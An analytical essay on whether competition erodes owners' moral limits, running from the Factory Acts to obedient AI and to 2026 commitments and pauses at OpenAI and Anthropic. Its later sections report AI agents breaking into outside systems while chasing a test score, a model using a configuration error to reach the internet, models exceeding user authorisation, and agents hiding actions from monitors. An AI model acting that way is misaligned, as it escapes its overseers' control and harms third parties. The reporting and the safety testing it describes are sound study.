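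In 1819 Parliament passed a much weaker law, which banned children under 9 from cotton mills, allowed those from 9 to 16 to work up to 12 hours a day, and provided no inspectors. Owen had more success with John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and member of Parliament. Toms and Shepherd report that Owen's lectures of 1836 and 1837 strongly influenced Fielden, who came to believe that an employer could shorten hours and still make a handsome profit. Fielden helped lead the campaign for the Act of 1847.

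### Rival countries

A British law could bind every mill in Lancashire but none in France or Belgium. Hoole warned the commissioners in 1833 that shorter hours would hand foreign competitors 40 million lb of yarn a year. One of the commissioners, John Welsford Cowell, collected figures on costs and found that yarn was considerably more expensive to make abroad. If so, British mills could give up some of their advantage and still undersell foreign mills.

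Some other countries also adopted limits instead of taking advantage of Britain's restraint. In July 1863 the Earl of Shaftesbury, who had led the campaign for factory laws in Parliament, told the House of Lords that at least twelve foreign countries had followed Britain's example. According to Hansard, he added that they had gone further than Britain and covered more trades. But such laws were not always enforced. Marx noted that France passed one in 1841 but paid no inspectors until 1853, and then only in one region.

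The peace treaty of 1919 created the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and workers negotiate common standards. The preamble to its constitution says that a nation which fails to adopt humane conditions of labour is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. Countries here face the same problem as the mills in the table. The ILO's first convention, also from 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. France would accept it only if Germany and Britain did too, as an owner in an assurance game would. Britain never ratified the convention.

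The potters could ask Parliament to bind their rivals, but no international parliament can bind governments. The ILO can investigate complaints and publish its findings, but it cannot send an inspector into a mill and fine the owner. Anyone who wants AI companies in several countries to slow down together faces the same difficulty.

### When a limit holds

An owner will obey a limit he dislikes if breaking it costs him more than it earns. In the example of the two mills, an owner who does not care about hours at all gains £600 a year by staying open while his rival closes. If inspectors catch half the offenders each year, a fine of more than £1,200 will deter him, but if they catch only one in ten, the fine has to be more than £6,000. Under the Act of 1833, a magistrate could impose at most £20 for one offence.

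Heavy penalties are no use if magistrates will not impose them. Shaftesbury told the Lords that some of the boys who climbed chimneys to sweep them started at age five. An Act already forbade the practice, but many householders and mill owners insisted on boys instead of brushes, and country magistrates let offenders off. He estimated that there were 2,000 such boys nationwide, but believed there were only one or two in London, which had three million people.

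The limit also has to cover the rivals who matter and the ways they can compete. The Blackburn agreement covered hours but apparently not expansion. The early Factory Acts covered textile mills but not potteries or workshops. By 1903, when *A History Of Factory Legislation* was published, regulation had spread to every manual worker in manufacturing. Marx thought Parliament had little choice but to extend the Acts, because other trades had adopted the factory system and older ones, such as baking, overworked people just as badly. Owners already under the Acts had a reason to welcome each extension if they competed for workers with the newly covered trades.

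Conscientious owners were too few to get these laws by themselves, so they depended on the workers. Most workers could not vote, but in 1844 the manufacturers wanted their support against the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. The manufacturers therefore could not easily oppose a stricter Factory Act at the same time. The workers' position was weaker in 1848, when the Chartists, who campaigned for working men to have the vote, were severely defeated. According to Marx, the owners openly revolted against the ten-hour limit soon afterwards. After the court decision of February 1850, workers held angry meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire, the inspectors warned the government of the danger, and Parliament changed the law within six months.

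The workers had supported the shorter day even though it cost them money. Where they could, owners had cut wages by at least a quarter in the slump of 1847 and as the new hours came in. Horner and his assistants then questioned 10,270 men in 181 factories, and about 70 per cent of them still preferred ten hours.

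## Whether owners of obedient AI would face the same pressure

Mill workers who wanted a ten-hour day were allies of conscientious owners. An owner whose AI systems did all the work would have no such allies, though he would also have no overseers to ignore his orders. Suppose his systems faithfully do what he intends, and his rivals have equally capable and obedient ones. Each owner's firm would then run as he ordered, but competition might still keep him from giving the orders he would prefer.

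### People as a cost

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition would push firms to replace people with AI even if each system did what its designers intended. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and the copy never gets tired. Employers must also pay social security contributions for people and follow minimum wage and safety rules, but few such obligations apply to machines. Firms that expect to automate a job also have less reason to train people for it. On this account, those who give in to these pressures will eventually replace those who resist.

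An owner who kept his human staff out of loyalty would be in much the same position as the spinner who paid higher wages. He could also face pressure to hand over his own decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers, so a firm that insisted on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive.

Suppose two firms use AI to keep accounts for small shops, at a cost of £100 a year for each shop (the figures are invented). Every day, each firm's system finds a change that would cut costs by 0.1 per cent. The first owner lets his system make each change immediately, and after a year his cost is about £69.40. The second owner considers each change for a week before allowing it. If she can consider several at the same time, her cost is about £69.90, which hardly matters. But if she can consider only one at a time,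 her cost is still about £95, and she falls further behind every week.

Obedience weakens this argument, however. Owners check decisions largely because they do not trust whoever makes them. A system that did what its owner intended could apply her principles to every change and reject the ones she would have rejected, without waiting for her. She would still bear the cost of rejecting those changes. She would also have to decide questions she had never considered, which a rival who cared only about profit would seldom need to do.

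The owner's living expenses are another cost. Suppose he has £10 million, earns 30 per cent a year on it and spends £100,000 a year on himself. He will never fall more than about 3.3 per cent behind an otherwise identical rival who spends nothing, because £100,000 soon becomes trivial relative to his capital. If he starts with £200,000 instead, the same spending ruins him in the fourth year. An owner's consumption would therefore threaten him mainly if he started out fairly poor, or if living became much more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues think it might, because AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials even while the economy produced more.

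Owners' values would also help them less in hiring. An engineer who believes in a firm's purpose may work there for less, but an AI system costs the same whatever the firm's purpose. Kulveit and colleagues point out that socially harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers. Unions would lose their leverage too, which would make it harder to repeat the campaign for the Factory Acts.

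In a milder version of the scenario, people stay rich through their investments or state payments, while more and more of the economy goes to building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. If every system obeys an owner, somebody must have ordered those computers. Competition could explain why, since an owner may order growth he does not want if he expects his rivals to order it.

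In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) reach a bleaker conclusion from Marxist premises. They predict that, unless a communist revolution prevents it, AI under capitalism will either make humanity obsolete or turn people into "transhumans working for a wage until the heat death of the universe". They regard AI as a new kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. Still, it would fit his idea of personified capital rather well, because an obedient system ordered to make money grow would carry out the order without wanting luxuries for itself.

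But the owner still gives the orders. The prediction holds only if no owner ever has enough rent to order anything beyond what competition requires, and Marx thought that successful owners could live in some luxury.

### Shortcuts and lowered standards

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expected AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They wrote that competition during such a period could shift power to the least conscientious countries or companies, because those most willing to take shortcuts on safety get ahead when a technology speeds up growth but is dangerous. Competition could also lead more conscientious ones to lower their standards to keep up.

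Competition displaces the more conscientious owners when power passes to the least conscientious. An owner who lowers their standards is at first only constrained, but is reshaped if they come to believe in the lower standards.

With obedient AI, standards would probably fall well before ownership changed. A mill owner who wanted longer hours needed overseers who would enforce them and workers who would put up with them. The owner of an obedient AI system only has to change an instruction, though he can change it back just as easily.

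### Displacement without a motive

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether displacement alone can change how AI systems behave. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model (a system that produces text) made by Anthropic, did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a task.

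Each copy began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost the copy 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but the copy paid 1 unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When a copy went bankrupt, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced it with a new one and gave it a rewritten version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the models about the prices, the bankruptcies or their own results, and they remembered nothing between rounds, so they could not have been trying to make money.

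The two markets still produced very different models. Where mistakes cost money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent on average over ten runs, and the models wrote more. In the market where words cost money, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The instructions that survived in that market included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of its ten runs, all the final copies descended from just one of the original twenty.

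Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they removed two copies at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewriting alone may therefore favour longer and more careful instructions, which would explain some of the rise to 94 per cent. It cannot explain the fall to 10 per cent, because it would have raised accuracy.

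Accuracy fell in the second market, although the market did not penalise it, because a model that works through a sum step by step is more likely to get it right but also writes more. Owners' values could disappear in the same way. If owners who worry about their staff also tend to deliberate for longer, a market that penalises only slowness will remove many of them, and concern for staff will become less common among owners.

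It is less clear how often this would happen outside the experiment. At the start, an average copy lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, and at that rate would go bankrupt in about five rounds. No copy had an owner with outside money who might have paid to keep it running if it was accurate. The second market also paid for wrong answers, which real customers would stop doing if they noticed. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor work is less likely to succeed where somebody checks it, and they tested only one model on one kind of task. The experiment is most relevant to values that customers cannot check, such as when a mill closed.

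### Delegates with no interests of their own

Obedient AI would also free owners from the people they now depend on. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about dictators, who need supporters to run the state and may fall if those supporters desert them. A dictator with loyal machines as officials and soldiers would not face that risk. Owners depend on their managers in a similar but milder way. When the law protected American managers from takeovers, they paid higher wages and let profits fall. An owner with obedient AI managers could recover that money and spend it on his own goals. A founder would have this freedom only if he controlled the company, because otherwise the AI would obey his investors.

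But his rivals would recover the same money. Suppose that managers' comforts add £5 to the cost of keeping each shop's accounts. If only one owner has replaced his managers, he has £5 a shop to spend as he likes. Once all the owners have replaced theirs, competition lowers the price by about £5 and nobody has anything extra. In Alchian's race, the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Inefficient managers had given a generous owner some protection, because his rivals could not run their firms as hard as they would have liked. Obedient AI would remove that protection.

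An owner could keep the benefit if he had a lead that others could not close. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might produce such leads. A leading company could file huge numbers of patents, influence the rules in its own favour, or secure scarce minerals and good power station sites before others saw their value.

Growth could also widen the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy whose size at time *t* is exp(*t*²), so that its growth rate keeps rising. If one group is one unit of time ahead of another, its economy is about 20 times as large when the trailing group is at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large when the trailing group is at *t* = 2. If both economies grew at the same fixed rate, the ratio would not change.

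An owner 150 times as rich as his nearest rival would presumably be free to act on almost any principle. But competition would already have selected which owner reached that position. If he had won by taking shortcuts on safety, he would have few scruples to act on.

### Copying rivals now and spending later

An owner without a lead could copy his rivals first and pursue his own goals later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, stated this idea in general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumed that for any strategy an AI system that does not share human goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". This means money, land and anything else useful for almost any purpose. The name comes from a proof in game theory in which one player adopts the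 strategy that supposedly would have beaten him.

The same reasoning applies to owners whose AI systems are equally capable. If a miser's system makes him rich by buying power stations, a philanthropist can tell hers to do the same. Her plan to spend the money on hospitals gives the miser no advantage until she carries it out.

Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he listed ways it could fail. One is that AI systems may not do what people want, which obedience rules out here. Another is that people are easy to kill, so a system that does not need them can make threats that they cannot make in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect extortion to favour callous groups, since a group that values many lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains that copying also fails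 when a rival can hide his strategy or when only one side can carry it out.

Some people also care less than others about the distant future, and they will have less influence over it. Christiano thought this would give their rivals only a one-time advantage. In the comments on his post, he added that people might hand their resources to an AI system that merely seemed like a good idea at the time.

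In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, argued that obedience can conflict with success. A system that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that works out his real goals and pursues them with superhuman planning, and rivals' systems could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind, such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", which would let the system choose the means. This reply works for an owner who mainly wants a fortune to spend later, but not for one who cares how his firm makes its money. That owner has to give narrower instructions, which can lose him customers.

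The philanthropist also has to stop waiting and spend eventually if she is to achieve anything. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) assumed that people have solved the problem of making AI do what they want, and then considered locust-like rivals, who care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. These rivals never stop to spend, so the philanthropist will begin to lose ground whenever she starts spending.

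This would matter less if she could defend what she already had. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and estimated that doing nothing about the locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Someone who owns a business on Earth has less protection, because a rival can take her customers without attacking anything. She may have to sell the business and put the money into land or a wide range of shares before she starts spending.

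### Limits that attract partners

Some moral limits are profitable because other people notice them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers AI systems that have goals of their own and can change them. It argues that if such systems competed hard enough and did not coordinate, each would have to sacrifice almost everything it cared about except survival. But a system could also gain by caring about its allies. If Bill and Cindy were alike except that not betraying friends made up 50 per cent of what Bill cared about and 51 per cent of what Cindy cared about, you would choose Cindy as an ally.

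In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) asked whether this kind of advantage would last. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued in 2023 that AI systems with strict moral limits may lose to systems without them, which can behave well or badly, whichever is more useful. Ao and Wu objected that a limit also changes how other people respond to whoever has accepted it.

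In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs and do business through AI agents. In their example, each person earns 3 if both deal honestly and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people want only the money. *Conditional cooperators* also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides are honest, so they deal honestly if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is, so without any help, conditional cooperators deal honestly only if they make up at least half the population, and sometimes not even then.

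Everyone then chooses between an ordinary agent, which will cheat on request, and a moral agent, which cannot cheat. Each person sees the other's choice before acting. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral agent knows it will be honest, so she is honest too, even if her own agent could cheat. Selfish people cheat the moral agent and never choose it, because they would lose the chance to cheat.

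When conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population but less than half, some of them use moral agents. The table gives the earnings calculated from the model's formulas.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral agents | Their average earnings | Selfish people's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
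| One-sixth | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without moral agents, everyone in these populations would cheat and earn 1. Moral agents therefore raise both groups' earnings, but they raise the selfish group's more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. As the share of conditional cooperators falls, so does the demand for moral agents, until only a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators and nobody uses a moral agent.

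This effect is weaker if people can see each other's agents only 80 per cent of the time, because a moral agent is then less useful. Demand for it ends when conditional cooperators are still about 21 per cent of the population. A moral agent that leaves its user free to cheat 10 per cent of the time strengthens the effect, because conditional cooperators find it more attractive and keep using it until they are down to about 15.5 per cent.

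The result can change completely if people may refuse to deal with someone after seeing his agent. Everybody, including the selfish, might then use a moral agent and turn away anyone without one. They would all earn 3, and conditional cooperators would stop declining. Ao and Wu prove that this can happen, but the same model has other outcomes in which selfish people still earn more.

Firms can usually choose their partners, so the version that allows refusal seems closer to business than the one with random meetings. But refusal helps only owners whose limits protect the people they deal with. A supplier has a good reason to prefer an owner who cannot cheat him, but no such reason to prefer one who gives his profits to a hospital.

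Owners who want to limit one another could use the same technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might enforce agreements that people cannot enforce today. AI delegates could also examine each side's secrets, negotiate, report only the terms and forget the rest. Such delegates might have helped the Blackburn manufacturers, but even a perfectly enforced agreement about hours would still have let the wealthier firms buy more looms.

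### How much room an owner would have

The more rivals an owner has, the more likely it is that at least one does not share his principles, and one is enough to undercut him. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of sharing them, the chance that all do is 81 per cent with two rivals but only about 12 per cent with twenty. A rival who did not share them could also expand much faster than a spinner, who had to build mills and find people to work in them, because he would only need to pay for more computing power.

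How long an owner can hold out against such a rival depends on his lead and on what his principles cost. Suppose he can keep a shop's accounts for £80 when his rivals' costs, and therefore the price, are £100. If they cut their costs by 10 per cent a year and he does not cut his, a principle that costs him £15 a shop starts losing him money after about six months. A £5 principle does so after about a year and a half, and a £1 principle after two years. If his £80 cost also falls by 10 per cent a year, he can keep the £15 principle alone for nearly three years before losing money, or the £5 one for about thirteen.

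Deferring his goals works only if he still has them when he is ready to spend. Faster growth would help, since he might make in three years a fortune that would once have taken thirty. If he has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing interest in his hospital, he is about 94 per cent likely to still want it after three years, but only about 55 per cent after thirty.

He might also leave the task to his AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by continually replacing it with fresh copies of a stored system. An owner could use the same method to have his hospital built after his death, even if his son would rather use the money for something else. But while the owner is alive, an obedient system must also follow his orders when he changes his mind. If years of competition have led him to enjoy growth for its own sake, his systems will reinvest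 the money meant for the hospital.

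## What AI companies did when commitments met competition

Nobody yet owns an AI system that reliably does what its owner intends, but the companies trying to build one already compete for customers, engineers and computing power. Two of them, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), committed early on to limits on how they would make money or how fast they would develop their models. Both have since given up some of these commitments, but each has also interrupted its own work for safety reasons.

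### OpenAI's cap on profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. As a nonprofit, it could not raise money by selling shares, while its main rival, DeepMind, belonged to Google. In 2019 OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. So if AGI turned out to be enormously profitable, most of the profit would be available for the mission.

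OpenAI gave up its profit cap in 2025. In a letter published that May, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the founders could not have foreseen needing "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute". He added that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many strong companies were competing. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the change would let the company raise the capital its mission required.

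OpenAI's new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds a stake of roughly 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The business is now a public benefit corporation, the form that Etsy chose not to adopt. Microsoft has the largest outside holding, at 27 per cent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). According to OpenAI, all shareholders now share proportionally in any rise in the company's value.

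As a hypothetical example, suppose the investors' capped claims total $1 trillion. If the company is worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but its 26 per cent of the shares is worth only $1.3 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its shares are worth $260 billion. This ignores extra shares the nonprofit will get if the company's value passes a certain level. The nonprofit is therefore better off with the shares unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

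Competition and investors are hard to separate as explanations for this change. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) describes the new form as meant to appeal to investors. But OpenAI needed so much of their money largely because its rivals were spending so much. Google could pay for its models from advertising profits, so it didn't have to ask anyone to accept a cap.

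The law explains why OpenAI didn't change more. In December 2024, it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The nonprofit kept its control partly because these officials could object to the plan. Taylor credits the talks with several other changes.

OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Most of that growth came before the new structure, so the growth is poor evidence that the cap was holding the company back. The cap may have made it harder to raise money for later models, but investors put in tens of billions of dollars while it was in force.

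### Anthropic's pledge to pause

CP24 (2026) describes Anthropic's founders as exiles from OpenAI who were worried about the dangers of AI. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Later versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar ones.

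Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic would still delay its work.

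| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
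| A close rival has weak safeguards | None to delay |

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix about competitors. Under the first commitment, Anthropic would give up part of a lead for safety, much as an owner spends a rent. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and two companies that are nearly level can both truthfully say they have none. The second commitment is like the mill owner's promise to close at six if he is confident that his neighbour will. The appendix leaves out the last row, although Anthropic says it wants to prepare for that situation.

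Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. In a post introducing the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It added that Washington had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and that some safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for any company acting alone. The post cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

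The last of these reasons would matter even to a company without competitors. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard, a company that promises to stop until it exists may have to stop for years. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put more weight on rivals in an interview with *TIME*. Futurism quotes him as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping would not help anyone. Semafor adds that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

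But competition had not yet forced Anthropic to choose between pausing and falling behind. In the new policy, Anthropic describes a careful company pausing while others go ahead, and says that "this situation has not yet arisen". It says in the accompanying post that the existing safeguards had been affordable. Marx's spinner abandons his principles after the price of yarn falls, whereas Anthropic changed its pledge because it expected trouble later. Anthropic can reasonably answer that abandoning the pledge during an emergency would have been worse. The pledge also gave Anthropic a financial reason to conclude that its models had not reached a threshold.

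### A contract that went to a rival

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon the week it changed its policy, but fear of losing the government's business seems unlikely to have been another reason for dropping the pledge. The dispute was about whether the military could use existing Claude models as it saw fit, and Anthropic did not give way.

Anthropic kept its principle and lost the work when the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for classified networks instead, Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI claims to share many of Anthropic's safety worries, but critics say the terms give the military wide latitude, including to watch US citizens.

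The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that its annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). A company that depended on defence contracts could not have refused so easily, but Anthropic had enough other customers to afford it. It might have grown faster with the Pentagon as a customer, so its growth does not show that refusing cost it nothing.

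### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the summer of 2026. In July, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped some *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

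Anthropic had incidents of its own. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do.

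During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression program. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI itself decided when its systems were safe enough to resume, so the people who judged the risk were also subject to any pressure to hurry.

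Even in a competitive market, these pauses may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, just as a spinner who cared only about money would stop a boiler that was about to burst. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. Businesses are also unlikely to pay for a model that exceeds its instructions. The pauses would be stronger evidence of conscience if OpenAI stopped for longer than its lawyers and customers would have required, but its public statements do not establish that it did.

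OpenAI's revenue apparently continued to rise. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that the figure was close to $70 billion, compared with a little over $40 billion reported in mid-August. Even if both figures are right, they are little evidence of what pausing cost OpenAI. It kept selling the models it had already trained, so the customers it might lose are those who would have bought later models. Anthropic had also interrupted some of its training, which limited how far either company could get ahead of the other.

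Rapid growth would also hide the damage at first. Suppose (again the figures are invented) that sales grow by 10 per cent a month at a company that never pauses and by 8 per cent at one that does. After three months the cautious company's sales have risen by 26 per cent and are only about 5 per cent below its rival's, so its managers could easily conclude that caution does no harm. After three years, though, its sales are about half its rival's.

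Anthropic also went through a halt it did not choose. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the company's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, fearing that hostile users could bypass their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that both were available again by 1 July. Anthropic's revenue at the end of that month suggests that a leading company can survive a brief interruption, but we cannot infer from it what would happen to a company that stopped for a year while its rivals carried on.

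### Asking for a common limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Fortune, 2026), up from an early count of 1,134 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Like the potters who petitioned for a law, the signatories wanted government to do what no firm could do alone, but they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further and said that companies had to coordinate to slow the race.

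In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training, and thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

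Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei left the limits on progress to joint action, which he said would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

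Altman agreed that AI companies should pace their work and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would be a much weaker limit, because a company could keep improving its models and use them internally. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

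Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported his example of a company acting alone in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). His view differs from the view of Meta's chief scientist, who had signed the employees' statement. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can accept a delay that other shareholders dislike.

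In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A common limit could help preserve its lead, much as the Factory Act of 1833 may have helped steam mills against water mills. This explanation fits Zuckerberg's position, since Meta was behind, but it fits Musk's less well, since xAI was also behind. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports, however, that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. He therefore had some reason to stay on good terms with it.

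American antitrust law, which protects competition, might also prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* When both mills in the valley closed at six, they sold less yarn at a higher price, and a court might have trouble telling whether they did so out of concern for the workers or to charge customers more. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support because of antitrust law.

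That support did not come. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also differs from the second step Amodei asked for, because an auditor can check a company's controls without limiting how fast it improves its models. Meta could sign it without giving up Zuckerberg's objection.

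### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these decisions has several possible explanations, which differ in what they predict the company would do next or what its private records would contain.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition | The company restores its commitment once its rivals accept the same one |
| Investors | The company changes its commitment when it needs money, on terms that investors requested |
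| Legal exposure | The company holds back after incidents that could lead to lawsuits, and only for as long as its lawyers advise |
| A sincere change of mind | Private papers from before the pressure make the same argument, and the company keeps its new policy after the pressure eases |
| Competition as an excuse | The company has money or a lead to spare, does not use it, and resists rules that would bind everyone |

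Investors' influence is clearest in the removal of OpenAI's profit cap. The company had written in December 2024 that investors putting in such large sums needed ordinary shares. We would need to know what investors offered with the cap in place to tell whether OpenAI had a choice. If some would have provided the same money on slightly worse terms, OpenAI could have kept the cap but chose not to.

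The most useful records of the training pauses would be those of discussions about when to resume. If OpenAI's lawyers were satisfied after five days and its safety staff asked for six more, legal exposure doesn't explain most of the 11-day pause. If the safety staff wanted a month and the executives refused because of Anthropic, competition cut the pause short. Amodei's embedded evaluators might see such discussions, though they would need permission to publish them.

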